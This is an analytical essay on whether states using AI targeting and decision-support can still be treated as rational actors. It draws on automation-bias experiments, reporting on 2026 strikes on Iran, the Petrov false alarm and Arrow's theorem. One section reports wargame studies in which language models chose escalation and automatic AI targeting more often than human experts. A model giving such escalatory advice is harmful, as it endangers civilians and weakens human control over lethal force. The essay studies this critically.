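| Consent required, and she always has time to finish | 10% | 100% |
| Consent required, and she withholds it if she can't finish | 2% | 20% |
| Consent required, and she gives it if she can't finish | 82% | 100% |
| No consent required, but she can stop the strike | 82% | 100% |

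The last two rows are the same because an officer who consents whenever time runs out has the same effect as an officer on the loop, even though the rule still requires her consent. She could instead refuse whenever time runs out, which would prevent nearly all the mistaken strikes. But State A would then fail to respond to four out of five real attacks, and a commander who fears losing the island may tell her that this is unacceptable. Experiments are needed to find out how often real approvers give in to such pressure.

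The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. State A's officer may know what to ask but not have time to get an answer. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, warn that time pressure can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful". They consider control meaningful only if the person can understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, intervene and be held accountable for the outcome.

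A long queue of decisions, like a short deadline, leaves less time for each one. Probasco reports that US Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour among themselves and did nothing else, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

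### The strikes on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war was still going on in late November. Official statements about AI in the campaign have been general. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that CENTCOM said in early March that its forces were using a range of AI tools to manage data. By then, they had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. On 11 March CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that the tools could turn hours or days of work into seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but he identified no particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* quotes him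 telling a Pentagon briefing in April that humans were "always in the loop".

Journalists and analysts have made more specific claims. Press reports named Maven and Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. CSIS states that the military used Maven in the first day's strikes and calls the 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets. His comment supports the worry about consent under pressure, but he was speaking from outside the operation. The published totals don't show how long operators had to review each target either. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, and planners may have approved some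 of the targets before the war.

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters, and press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't say with confidence where the chain failed. Outdated intelligence would suggest that data fusion failed, and an ignored warning would suggest a failure at approval or just before it, though a person might have made either mistake without AI.

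Iran's representative told the UN Security Council on 24 November that the United States had used Maven and Claude to identify and prioritise targets and to provide coordinates. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) records that he cited published reports as confirmation. Iranian intelligence may know more, but Iran's public account of the US decision chain relied on much the same press reports that were available to everyone else.

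A contract can also determine what the chain will do in a crisis. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic challenged the label in court, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. A government that replaces the language model in its decision chain may get different advice from the same data.

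### Other systems and their oversight

Ukrainian forces use Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and produce recommendations, according to Kahn and colleagues. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) says the US Department of Defense reported 378 AI use cases in February 2026. That count includes many uses other than advice on the use of force, so it is a poor measure of how many decisions AI influences.

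American policy favours faster adoption. A strategy issued in January 2026 calls for an "AI first" force, and on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic weapons (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). But in February the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). Such a rule would determine who must consent, but it would help State A's officer only if it also gave her more time.

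### Strategic advice and nuclear weapons

Lushenko writes that American political and military officials have experimented with AI in strategic-level deliberations, where leaders debate using force abroad rather than choose targets during a war. Much less is public about these experiments than about Maven. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more in such deliberations when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision and some human control. His survey measured attitudes, so it can't show whether any leader has followed AI advice in a real crisis.

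Military exercises come somewhat closer to a crisis decision. The Army's V Corps used Maven in a simulated defence of NATO's eastern flank, an exercise that supports the alliance's deterrence plans. The Army's own account, DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, compares Maven to a "digital spotter", which suggests that it helped find targets and did not advise on whether to fight. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, has predicted that armies could deploy autonomous AI staff officers by 2030.

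The strikes on Iran involved conventional weapons, so they are weak evidence of how a state would handle nuclear ones. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that nuclear forces have used automation since the 1960s, though the older systems did not use machine learning. In the American system for sending launch orders, a person had to activate the process, and machines then delivered the order to commanders in the field. In 1983 a Soviet warning system gave a false warning of an American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction to his superiors. A machine-learning system might detect a real launch sooner, but Horowitz notes that developers would have to train it on simulated data because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks.

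Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control of launch decisions, but that decision comes near the end of the chain. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Philip Reiner write that policy has kept AI out of launch decisions while AI enters the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command. A president could therefore decide alone whether to launch and still rely on an AI system's estimate that an attack was under way.

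## When a person approves an AI recommendation, who has decided?

State A's officer gives the final consent to a strike, just as a president gives the final order to launch. If that consent is an independent judgment, deterrence theory can still treat whoever gives it as the decision-maker. An approval is independent if the approver would have refused the same AI recommendation had she judged the facts or the consequences differently.

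Suppose the machine recommends a strike, but State B convinces the officer, whose consent the rules require, that it would start a disastrous war. If she relies on her own judgment, she refuses. But if she defers to the machine in 60 percent of the cases where she disagrees with its recommendation, the chance of a strike is still 60 percent, even though State B has persuaded her.

Approval records don't show how often people defer to the machine. An officer who approves 98 of 100 recommendations may have checked them all and found two bad ones, or may have looked closely at only two. Researchers therefore study disagreements. They ask people for their own answer, show them the machine's, and count how many change their minds. Accepting a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it is called automation bias, and rejecting its advice in favour of human judgment, even when the machine is at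 least as accurate, is called algorithm aversion.

### Random advice about a missile strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated a drone operation. Participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children but did not tell them that the robot's advice was random.

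The first experiment tested 135 people in a laboratory with a robot, and the second tested 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. They hardly ever changed an answer that the robot had confirmed. Their decisions about the missile went against their first identification in 61.9 percent of the laboratory disagreements and 66.7 percent of the online ones. Following the robot also made them less accurate. When the robot disagreed, laboratory participants went from 72.1 percent of answers right to 53.8 percent, and online participants fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

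People were more likely to give way when they doubted their own answer. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who switched had rated theirs at 49. After switching, they rated their confidence at 48, so they were about as unsure of the robot's answer as they had been of their own. The robot's appearance mattered little. In the online disagreements, participants switched 67.9 percent of the time when the robot was a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1 percent of the time when it was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box, which looks much more like military software.

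Giving way to a machine is not always foolish. Suppose a participant believes that her own answers are right with probability q and the robot's with probability r, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds that it is her are

q(1 − r) to r(1 − q)

She should therefore switch whenever r is greater than q. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so most of them had good reason to switch, given their beliefs. Their belief about the robot was wrong, because r was only 0.5, but nobody told them during the task which answers had been right. A real approver may have the same problem. State A's officer might have to decide about the second group of ships before she learns whether the first was hostile.

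Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating it with trained personnel. Their study is still good evidence that ordinary people can hand over a decision about killing to an AI while formally making it themselves.

### Aircraft identification, in nine countries and at West Point

People seemed less pliable in another experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers decided at random whether the advice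 was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers in response to AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for those with a little more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The differences are fairly small, and almost nobody in the sample was an expert. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

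The two experiments count different things, so these rates can't be compared directly with the much higher ones for the robot. Horowitz and Kahn include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to change anything. Advice that is randomly right half the time will contradict a participant in about half the rounds, however skilled the participant. A rate of 25 percent over all rounds could therefore mean that people gave way in as many as half of their disagreements with the adviser.

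Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias and aversion, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
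|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake. They also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they had read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases.

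Military training may explain the gap in automation bias between the cadets and the public, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, and the public's practice score of 52 percent was close to guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. But they had surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the adjustment may not capture everything that changed over the next three years.

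The last row of the table probably exaggerates how much both groups distrusted the AI. It suggests that they ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues describe the rounds they counted as ones in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's answer. But they counted 516 rounds for the cadets, and if 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in 44 percent of those rounds, there would be only about 519 rounds with advice in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and changed nothing would then count as averse to algorithms.

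A rough correction makes the cadets look quite discerning. Assume that half the advice was right and that 77 percent of the cadets' first answers were right, as in practice. Out of 100 rounds with right advice, 77 needed no change. The cadets kept their first answer in about 89, so they rejected the advice in about 12 of the 23 rounds where they had been wrong. Out of 100 rounds with wrong advice, the AI contradicted a right answer in 77, and the cadets gave way in about 8. On these assumptions, they accepted right advice about half the time when they were wrong and gave way to wrong advice about one time in nine when they were right. People who behave like this are making up their own minds, though they would do better to accept advice a little more often.

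### Why some people give way and others don't

The biggest difference between the experiments may be whether people could check the advice. The cadets had the aircraft and the guide in front of them, but the drone participants had only a fading memory of an image, so the robot's advice was almost the only new evidence they could get. An approver in a real decision chain could be in either position. She can compare a photograph of a missile launcher with the software's label, but she can't easily check a score that combines 179 sources.

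Reliable software can also weaken independent judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Deferring to accurate software is sensible up to a point. Suppose a system's recommendations are right 99 percent of the time. An officer who approves everything is wrong in 1 percent of cases. Another officer checks everything, catches 90 percent of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects 2 percent of the right ones. She is wrong in about 2.1 percent of cases.

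With these numbers, the careful officer still does better if a mistaken strike is at least 2.2 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. State A's planners thought it three times as bad, so they should want her to check. But a commander who ranks officers by their number of mistakes will prefer the one who approves everything, and that officer's own view of State B has no effect on whether the missiles are launched.

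People have died both when operators relied too heavily on automated systems and when they wrongly rejected what those systems told them. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame a combination of human and machine failures, including an error in an automated aid and a habit of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Deterrence theorists should find the second case easier to handle because the crew made the decision themselves, terrible as it was.

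Advice can also change what people value. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets spent three months of command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets changed their choice: 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human, nearly the same proportion. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

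The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked repeatedly. Few of those who switched said they were obeying the adviser. Most explained their new choice in moral terms, such as that soldiers had accepted the risks of war and civilians had not. An inquiry that interviewed them afterwards would probably conclude that each had reached an independent judgment.

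Human advisers influenced the cadets just as much, and deterrence theory has always treated a leader who listens to advisers as the one who decides. So an AI system's influence on an approver doesn't by itself undermine the theory. But the approver's power over the adviser also matters. As Krasner stressed, a president can choose and dismiss his advisers, whereas State A's officer didn't choose her software, and it gives her one recommendation.

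### What senior officers say about trusting AI

The people in these experiments were students, members of the public and cadets. Lushenko instead surveyed officers with decades of service at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The armed forces will choose their generals and admirals from this group. He showed each officer nine descriptions of a new military AI technology in a large war. He randomly varied features such as the technology's precision and the number of civilians killed, to estimate how much each feature affected trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

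Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, with the highest level lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between people and the machine. Adoption of the same technology by an adversary such as China made no clear difference. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

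Lushenko concludes that officers do not simply defer to machines, but his survey is weak evidence about approvals in a crisis. The number of civilians killed mattered most in the survey, but an approver learns that number only after the strike. The survey also described technology used by an army already at war, so it provides little evidence about whether officers would follow advice on starting one. Sceptical people can still defer to a machine, as the drone participants did when they followed the robot while doubting its answer. Lushenko also notes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

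### What the tasks leave out

No participant in these experiments could kill anyone or lose a war. Fear of a catastrophe might make a real approver more careful, or it might make her defer to whatever looks most authoritative. In the drone experiment, participants were less willing to abandon an identification as civilian than one as enemy, which is a slight hint of caution.

The experiments also only partly reproduced the time pressure of a crisis. Participants in the aircraft experiment had 7 or 10 seconds for their first look, less than the 90 seconds State A's officer gets, but they only had to compare a few shapes. Participants in the drone experiment could study the final image for as long as they liked. Neither experiment required people to call another ship, consult a lawyer or consider what an adversary would do next.

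In all the behavioural experiments, people gave their own answers before they saw any advice. In a system like Maven, the approver usually first sees the problem through the recommendation, often with the options already listed. Having to commit to an answer first may help people resist advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that deliberating before the advice appears might reduce overtrust. If they are right, approvers in the field may give way more often than participants in the laboratory.

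The experiments also can't reproduce the effect of months on duty. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the AI was wrong in about half the rounds. A real warning system may be silent for weeks and then produce several false alarms in a night. An officer may start dismissing alarms after many false ones, or stop reading recommendations after a long run of good ones. Kahn and colleagues also note that their design could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss a threat because the machine gave no alert.

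Commanders were also missing. An officer whose standing orders require her to trust the software too much may approve a bad strike even if she has no bias of her own.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known case of a person disbelieving a machine in a nuclear crisis is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was on duty that night in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He had no authority to launch anything. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, and a warning from him could have left the Soviet leadership with only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a malfunction instead. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

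Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews many years later. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve a huge number of missiles, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He was also an engineer who knew the warning system well, and he thought it had gone into service before it was ready. Even so, he said he had not been certain.

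Some invented numbers show how much this knowledge could matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 1,000, and the system was 100 times as likely to raise an alarm during an attack as at any other time. After the alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 9 percent. Now suppose a false alarm was 20 times as likely as a real attack to show only five missiles. The chance falls to about 0.5 percent. The satellite system supplied the number of missiles, and Petrov supplied the knowledge that a real attack would probably involve many more.

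A modern approver might find it harder to do what Petrov did. If software combines satellite and radar data into a single score, the score already includes the radar's failure to detect missiles, and she can't use the radar as a separate check unless the system shows her its data. She could still ask why an enemy would send only five missiles, if she knew enough about the enemy and had time to think. Horowitz worries that a future Petrov might trust an AI system too much to look for an error, or that a government confident in its software might no longer employ anyone in his position.

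People remember Petrov because he was right. An officer who reasoned the same way during a small but genuine attack would have delayed the warning. One case isn't enough to estimate how often officers catch a machine's mistakes, but it shows that a person in the chain can judge independently under extreme pressure, and that this takes knowledge that the machine doesn't provide.

### Would a model give the same advice as experts?

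If approvers often give way to an AI adviser, it matters whether it favours the actions they would choose themselves. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a wargame, a simulated conflict in which players make the decisions. In the game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Language models then played the same game by simulating teams of experts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

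The game offered 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The researchers counted a match when they found no statistically significant difference, but with only 48 human teams they could have missed real differences. Where they differed in the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to tell American forces to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let a new AI-enabled weapon choose targets automatically. In the second move, all three were more likely to choose a rapid increase in arms production.

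The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American troops, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. When the researchers included these priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. The simulated advisers also hardly argued, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices, so a leader who wanted a cautious second opinion could not have got one by asking these models for a more cautious adviser.

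After a restrained first move, the human teams also turned to aggressive actions in the second move less often than the models did, 65 percent of the time compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The estimate for the human teams could be off by about 15 points either way. No human approved or refused the models' choices in this experiment, so it can't show how many of their aggressive choices a person would have approved. But an approver who gave way in 60 percent of disagreements would have let most of them through.

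Researchers have run other crisis games without expert teams for comparison. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which eight copies of a model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of the game.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. He found sophisticated strategic reasoning, some of which supported Schelling's ideas about commitment, and he argued that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. The models played one another and were not compared with experts, so the results do not show whether a current model would give State A's officer different advice from the experts on her staff.

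## Can a chain of people and machines be treated as one rational actor?

Even if everyone in State A's decision chain judges independently and its software advises as well as any expert, the as-if defence works only if the whole chain behaves like one rational actor, and it may not. Bendor and Hammond say that scholars treat a state as a single actor mainly to save their effort for studying how states deal with one another. They also note that this simplification implies transitive preferences, so a state that prefers a warning to a strike, and a strike to waiting, must prefer a warning to waiting. The invented crisis at sea can be extended to show how sensible participants might fail to act as one.

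### A strike that most of the chain opposes

In this version of the crisis, State A's rules allow a strike on the approaching ships if the approach is hostile and force is necessary, meaning nothing milder would stop the ships in time. An AI system, an intelligence officer and a commander each assess both premises. The intelligence officer thinks the ships are hostile but would turn back if warned. The commander thinks only force could stop them but believes they are on a routine patrol.

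| | Is the approach hostile? | Is force necessary? | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence officer | Yes | No | No |
| Commander | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If State A asks all three whether to strike, the answer is no, by two to one. But suppose it holds a majority vote on hostility at the assessment stage and another on necessity at the planning stage. Both votes pass, so the rules authorise a strike and the missiles fire, although only the AI system's assessment supported a strike.

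The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had found it in courts where three judges decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it and therefore whether he is liable. List and Pettit add a more extreme example, in which three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of three premises: the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If State A added a third premise, for example that the risk of a wider war is acceptable, it could launch a strike that no person or machine in the chain had favoured.

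This need not be rare. Each of the three participants can accept both premises, only the first, only the second or neither, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns. The chain that settles the premises separately strikes in 16 of them, and in 6 of those 16 only one participant favours a strike. If every pattern were equally likely, more than a third of the chain's strikes would lack majority support. Real participants look at much of the same data, so they would agree more often than this assumption implies.

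Armed forces seldom vote, but they can have the same problem when they divide decisions by expertise. If State A lets the intelligence officer decide whether the ships are hostile and the commander decide whether force is necessary, it will fire its missiles even though both of them oppose firing.

The example weakens the as-if defence less than it first seems to. State A acted as a single rational mind would if it believed both premises, and an observer who inferred those beliefs from the strike would find them consistent. But if State B's spies had learned that both officers opposed a strike, they might have predicted restraint. To predict the strike, they also needed to know how State A combined its judgments.

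### Why a different voting rule doesn't solve the problem

List and Pettit proved that the dilemma extends beyond majority voting. If a procedure works for any combination of rational individual judgments, gives every participant equal weight and settles every question in the same way, it cannot guarantee collective judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows logically from them.

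An army routinely gives up some of these demands. It can let a senior officer's judgments override everyone else's, which makes the collective judgments as consistent as hers. It can also settle the premises first and derive the conclusion from them, which is how State A came to strike. But people may not agree on which questions to settle first. A minister who is sure that the island isn't worth a war might reason backwards from that conclusion and decide that force can't be necessary.

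The chain could also require wider agreement. With three connected questions, List and Pettit's formula requires more than two-thirds support for each judgment to guarantee consistency, so a chain with three participants would need unanimity. State A's three participants are not unanimous on any question, so the chain would have no collective view while the ships kept approaching.

The dilemma also disappears if the participants' views are similar enough. For example, if the officers defer to the AI system, all three hold the same judgments. So habits that make an approver less independent can make the state look more like a unitary actor.

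### How the menu can change the choice

Suppose one officer makes the final decision, and she prefers a warning to a strike and a strike to waiting. On Monday the software offers her a choice between striking and waiting, and she strikes. On Thursday, in an identical situation, it offers her a choice between warning and striking, and she warns.

The officer's preferences never changed, but an observer in State B who thinks all three options were open both times will conclude that State A preferred a strike to a warning on Monday and a warning to a strike on Thursday. He may suspect a change of policy or decide that State A is irrational. If he knew which options the software had shown her, he could work out her whole ranking. She chose a strike over waiting on Monday and a warning over a strike on Thursday, so she ranks a warning first, a strike second and waiting last.

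The menus might differ for a trivial reason. Perhaps the software lists options only for units connected to its network, and the patrol boat that could have delivered a warning was offline on Monday. The officer could still have reached the boat by radio, but nothing on her screen showed that she could.

People have long used menus of options to influence their superiors. Bendor and Hammond quote Allison's remark that an organisation may protect its interests by offering "one real alternative framed by two extremes". State A's staff, for instance, might offer a choice between abandoning the island, striking the ships and bombing State B's ports. An officer who knows her staff may guess what they want and ask for something else. But she has only 90 seconds, and she has less reason to be suspicious of software, whose designers may have left out an option years ago without meaning to steer anyone.

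Menus matter even more when the software proposes a single action and the officer can only accept it or wait. This officer ranks both a strike and a warning above waiting, so she would accept either, and the software's ranking determines which one happens. If it puts a strike first, State A will strike in every crisis of this kind, and State B will see a consistent state that prefers strikes. The as-if treatment then predicts State A's behaviour well, but it attributes to State A a preference that the officer with the final say does not hold.

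### Arrow's theorem

The best-known result about combining preferences began with a doubt about treating states as individuals. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), the economist recalls a summer in the late 1940s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, where analysts were applying game theory to relations with the Soviet Union. The theory derived its payoffs from individuals' preferences, which troubled Olaf Helmer, a philosopher at RAND, because the two countries "were not individuals". Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this, and Helmer asked him to write up the explanation. Arrow tried one rule after another for combining individual rankings into a collective one, and eventually proved that no rule could meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

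State A's chain can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the three participants rank the options, from best to worst, as follows:

- AI system: strike, warn, wait
- Intelligence officer: warn, wait, strike
- Commander: wait, strike, warn

The commander would rather wait, but if State A is going to act, she doesn't want a warning to give away the surprise. Two of the three rankings put a strike above a warning, two put a warning above waiting, and two put waiting above a strike. Each participant's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

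The outcome then depends on the order of the comparisons. If the chain first compares a strike with a warning, the strike wins but then loses to waiting, so State A waits. If it starts with a warning and waiting, State A strikes, and if it starts with waiting and a strike, State A sends a warning. An engineer who rearranged the stages to save time could change what State A does without changing anyone's preferences.

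The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern form of the result. Whenever there are more than two options, no procedure for combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
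- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no "dictator", a person whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Despite the theorem, majority voting produces a consistent ranking if everyone judges the options along one scale and prefers those nearer to their own ideal. Arrow worked this out too, but another economist, Duncan Black, published it first. In the example, the options run from waiting to a warning to a strike, and the cycle arises because the commander ranks both waiting and a strike above a warning.

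Arrow's theorem does not normally apply to a hierarchy, because a hierarchy violates the theorem's last condition, that no one person decides for the group. Arrow told Kelly that there was no particular problem "if you let one person make the decision". Even if the majority preferences of Kennedy's advisers had been cyclic for all thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, American policy would still have been as consistent as Kennedy himself.

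### When one person's ranking still prevails

Someone who can only approve or refuse proposals is not a dictator in Arrow's sense. A more cautious officer might rank a warning first, waiting second and a strike last. The software ranks a strike first, a warning second and waiting last, and it proposes only its top option. In effect, the software chooses between a strike and a warning, and the officer chooses between that proposal and waiting.

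The software proposes a strike, she refuses, and State A does nothing, even though both rankings put a warning above doing nothing. If the software had also offered a warning as an option, she would have chosen it. State B may conclude from the inaction that State A considers the ships harmless.

Arrow at first thought that a group might avoid his result by giving different people the last word on different pairs of options. He found that this doesn't work, because if the group's ranking has to be transitive, "dictatorship sort of propagates itself" from one pair to the others. State A's division of labour has the same problem. The software ranks a strike above a warning, while the officer ranks a warning above waiting and waiting above a strike, so the combined ranking is circular. State A can guarantee a consistent ranking, whatever the two prefer, only if one of them has the last word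 on all three comparisons.

Loosening Arrow's conditions does not help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied groups whose strict preferences are transitive but whose ties need not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that if such a group meets Arrow's other conditions, apart from the ban on a dictator, each member of some ruling set has a veto. The group prefers one option to another if all these members do, but not if any of them strictly prefers the reverse. A chain that needs both a machine's recommendation and a person's consent has a similar structure. When the two disagree, the chain has no collective preference, so its action depends on the default its designers chose.

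A follower can also be mistaken for a dictator. The encyclopedia describes a committee member called Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, he is always on the winning side, so he meets the formal definition of a dictator although he never leads anyone. If an officer adopts whatever the software ranks first, as many people did in the drone experiment, her choices would match State A's actions just as reliably. Whether her ranking prevails depends on what State A would do if her ranking changed and the software's did not.

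By this test, some chains of people and machines have a real decision-maker. A president may receive AI estimates for two days, argue with advisers, ask for another option and then choose a blockade. If the forces obey, the action depends on the president's ranking of the options, and the AI system plays much the same role as an intelligence agency. An officer who has 90 seconds to act on a single recommendation fails the test, even if the law gives her the same power to decide.

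### The case for treating the chain as an agent

Other philosophers think a group can be an agent in its own right, without a dictator. *Collective Wisdom*, a paper on combining judgments, contrasts groups that have a procedure for forming collective beliefs, such as expert panels and courts, with a random crowd of pedestrians, which is too loosely connected to be an agent. List and Pettit developed this account, in which agency depends on organisation. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* draws a parallel between groups and AI systems, because both can be goal-directed agents that are not human. If that is right, a chain that combines the two could also be an agent.

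List and Pettit stress that a group has to keep its judgments consistent over time. They imagine a political party that promises in January to lower taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier promises limit what it can consistently say. A state faces the same task when it has announced a policy on foreign warships and more warships arrive. If it checks each decision against its earlier ones and revises whatever doesn't fit, it can behave as one agent even though its members disagree.

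Software may help a state decide consistently. Suppose State A has three watch officers who recommend a strike when they put the probability of hostility above 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 respectively. Given the same estimate of 0.8, the first two recommend a strike and the third advises waiting, so State A's response depends on who is on duty. A system with one threshold would give the same recommendation for that estimate at any hour. It could also search years of decisions for a precedent and flag a contradiction that tired ministers would miss. A divided cabinet may reverse itself whenever one faction leaves the room, so a state with a well-designed system might fit the unitary model better than many past governments did.

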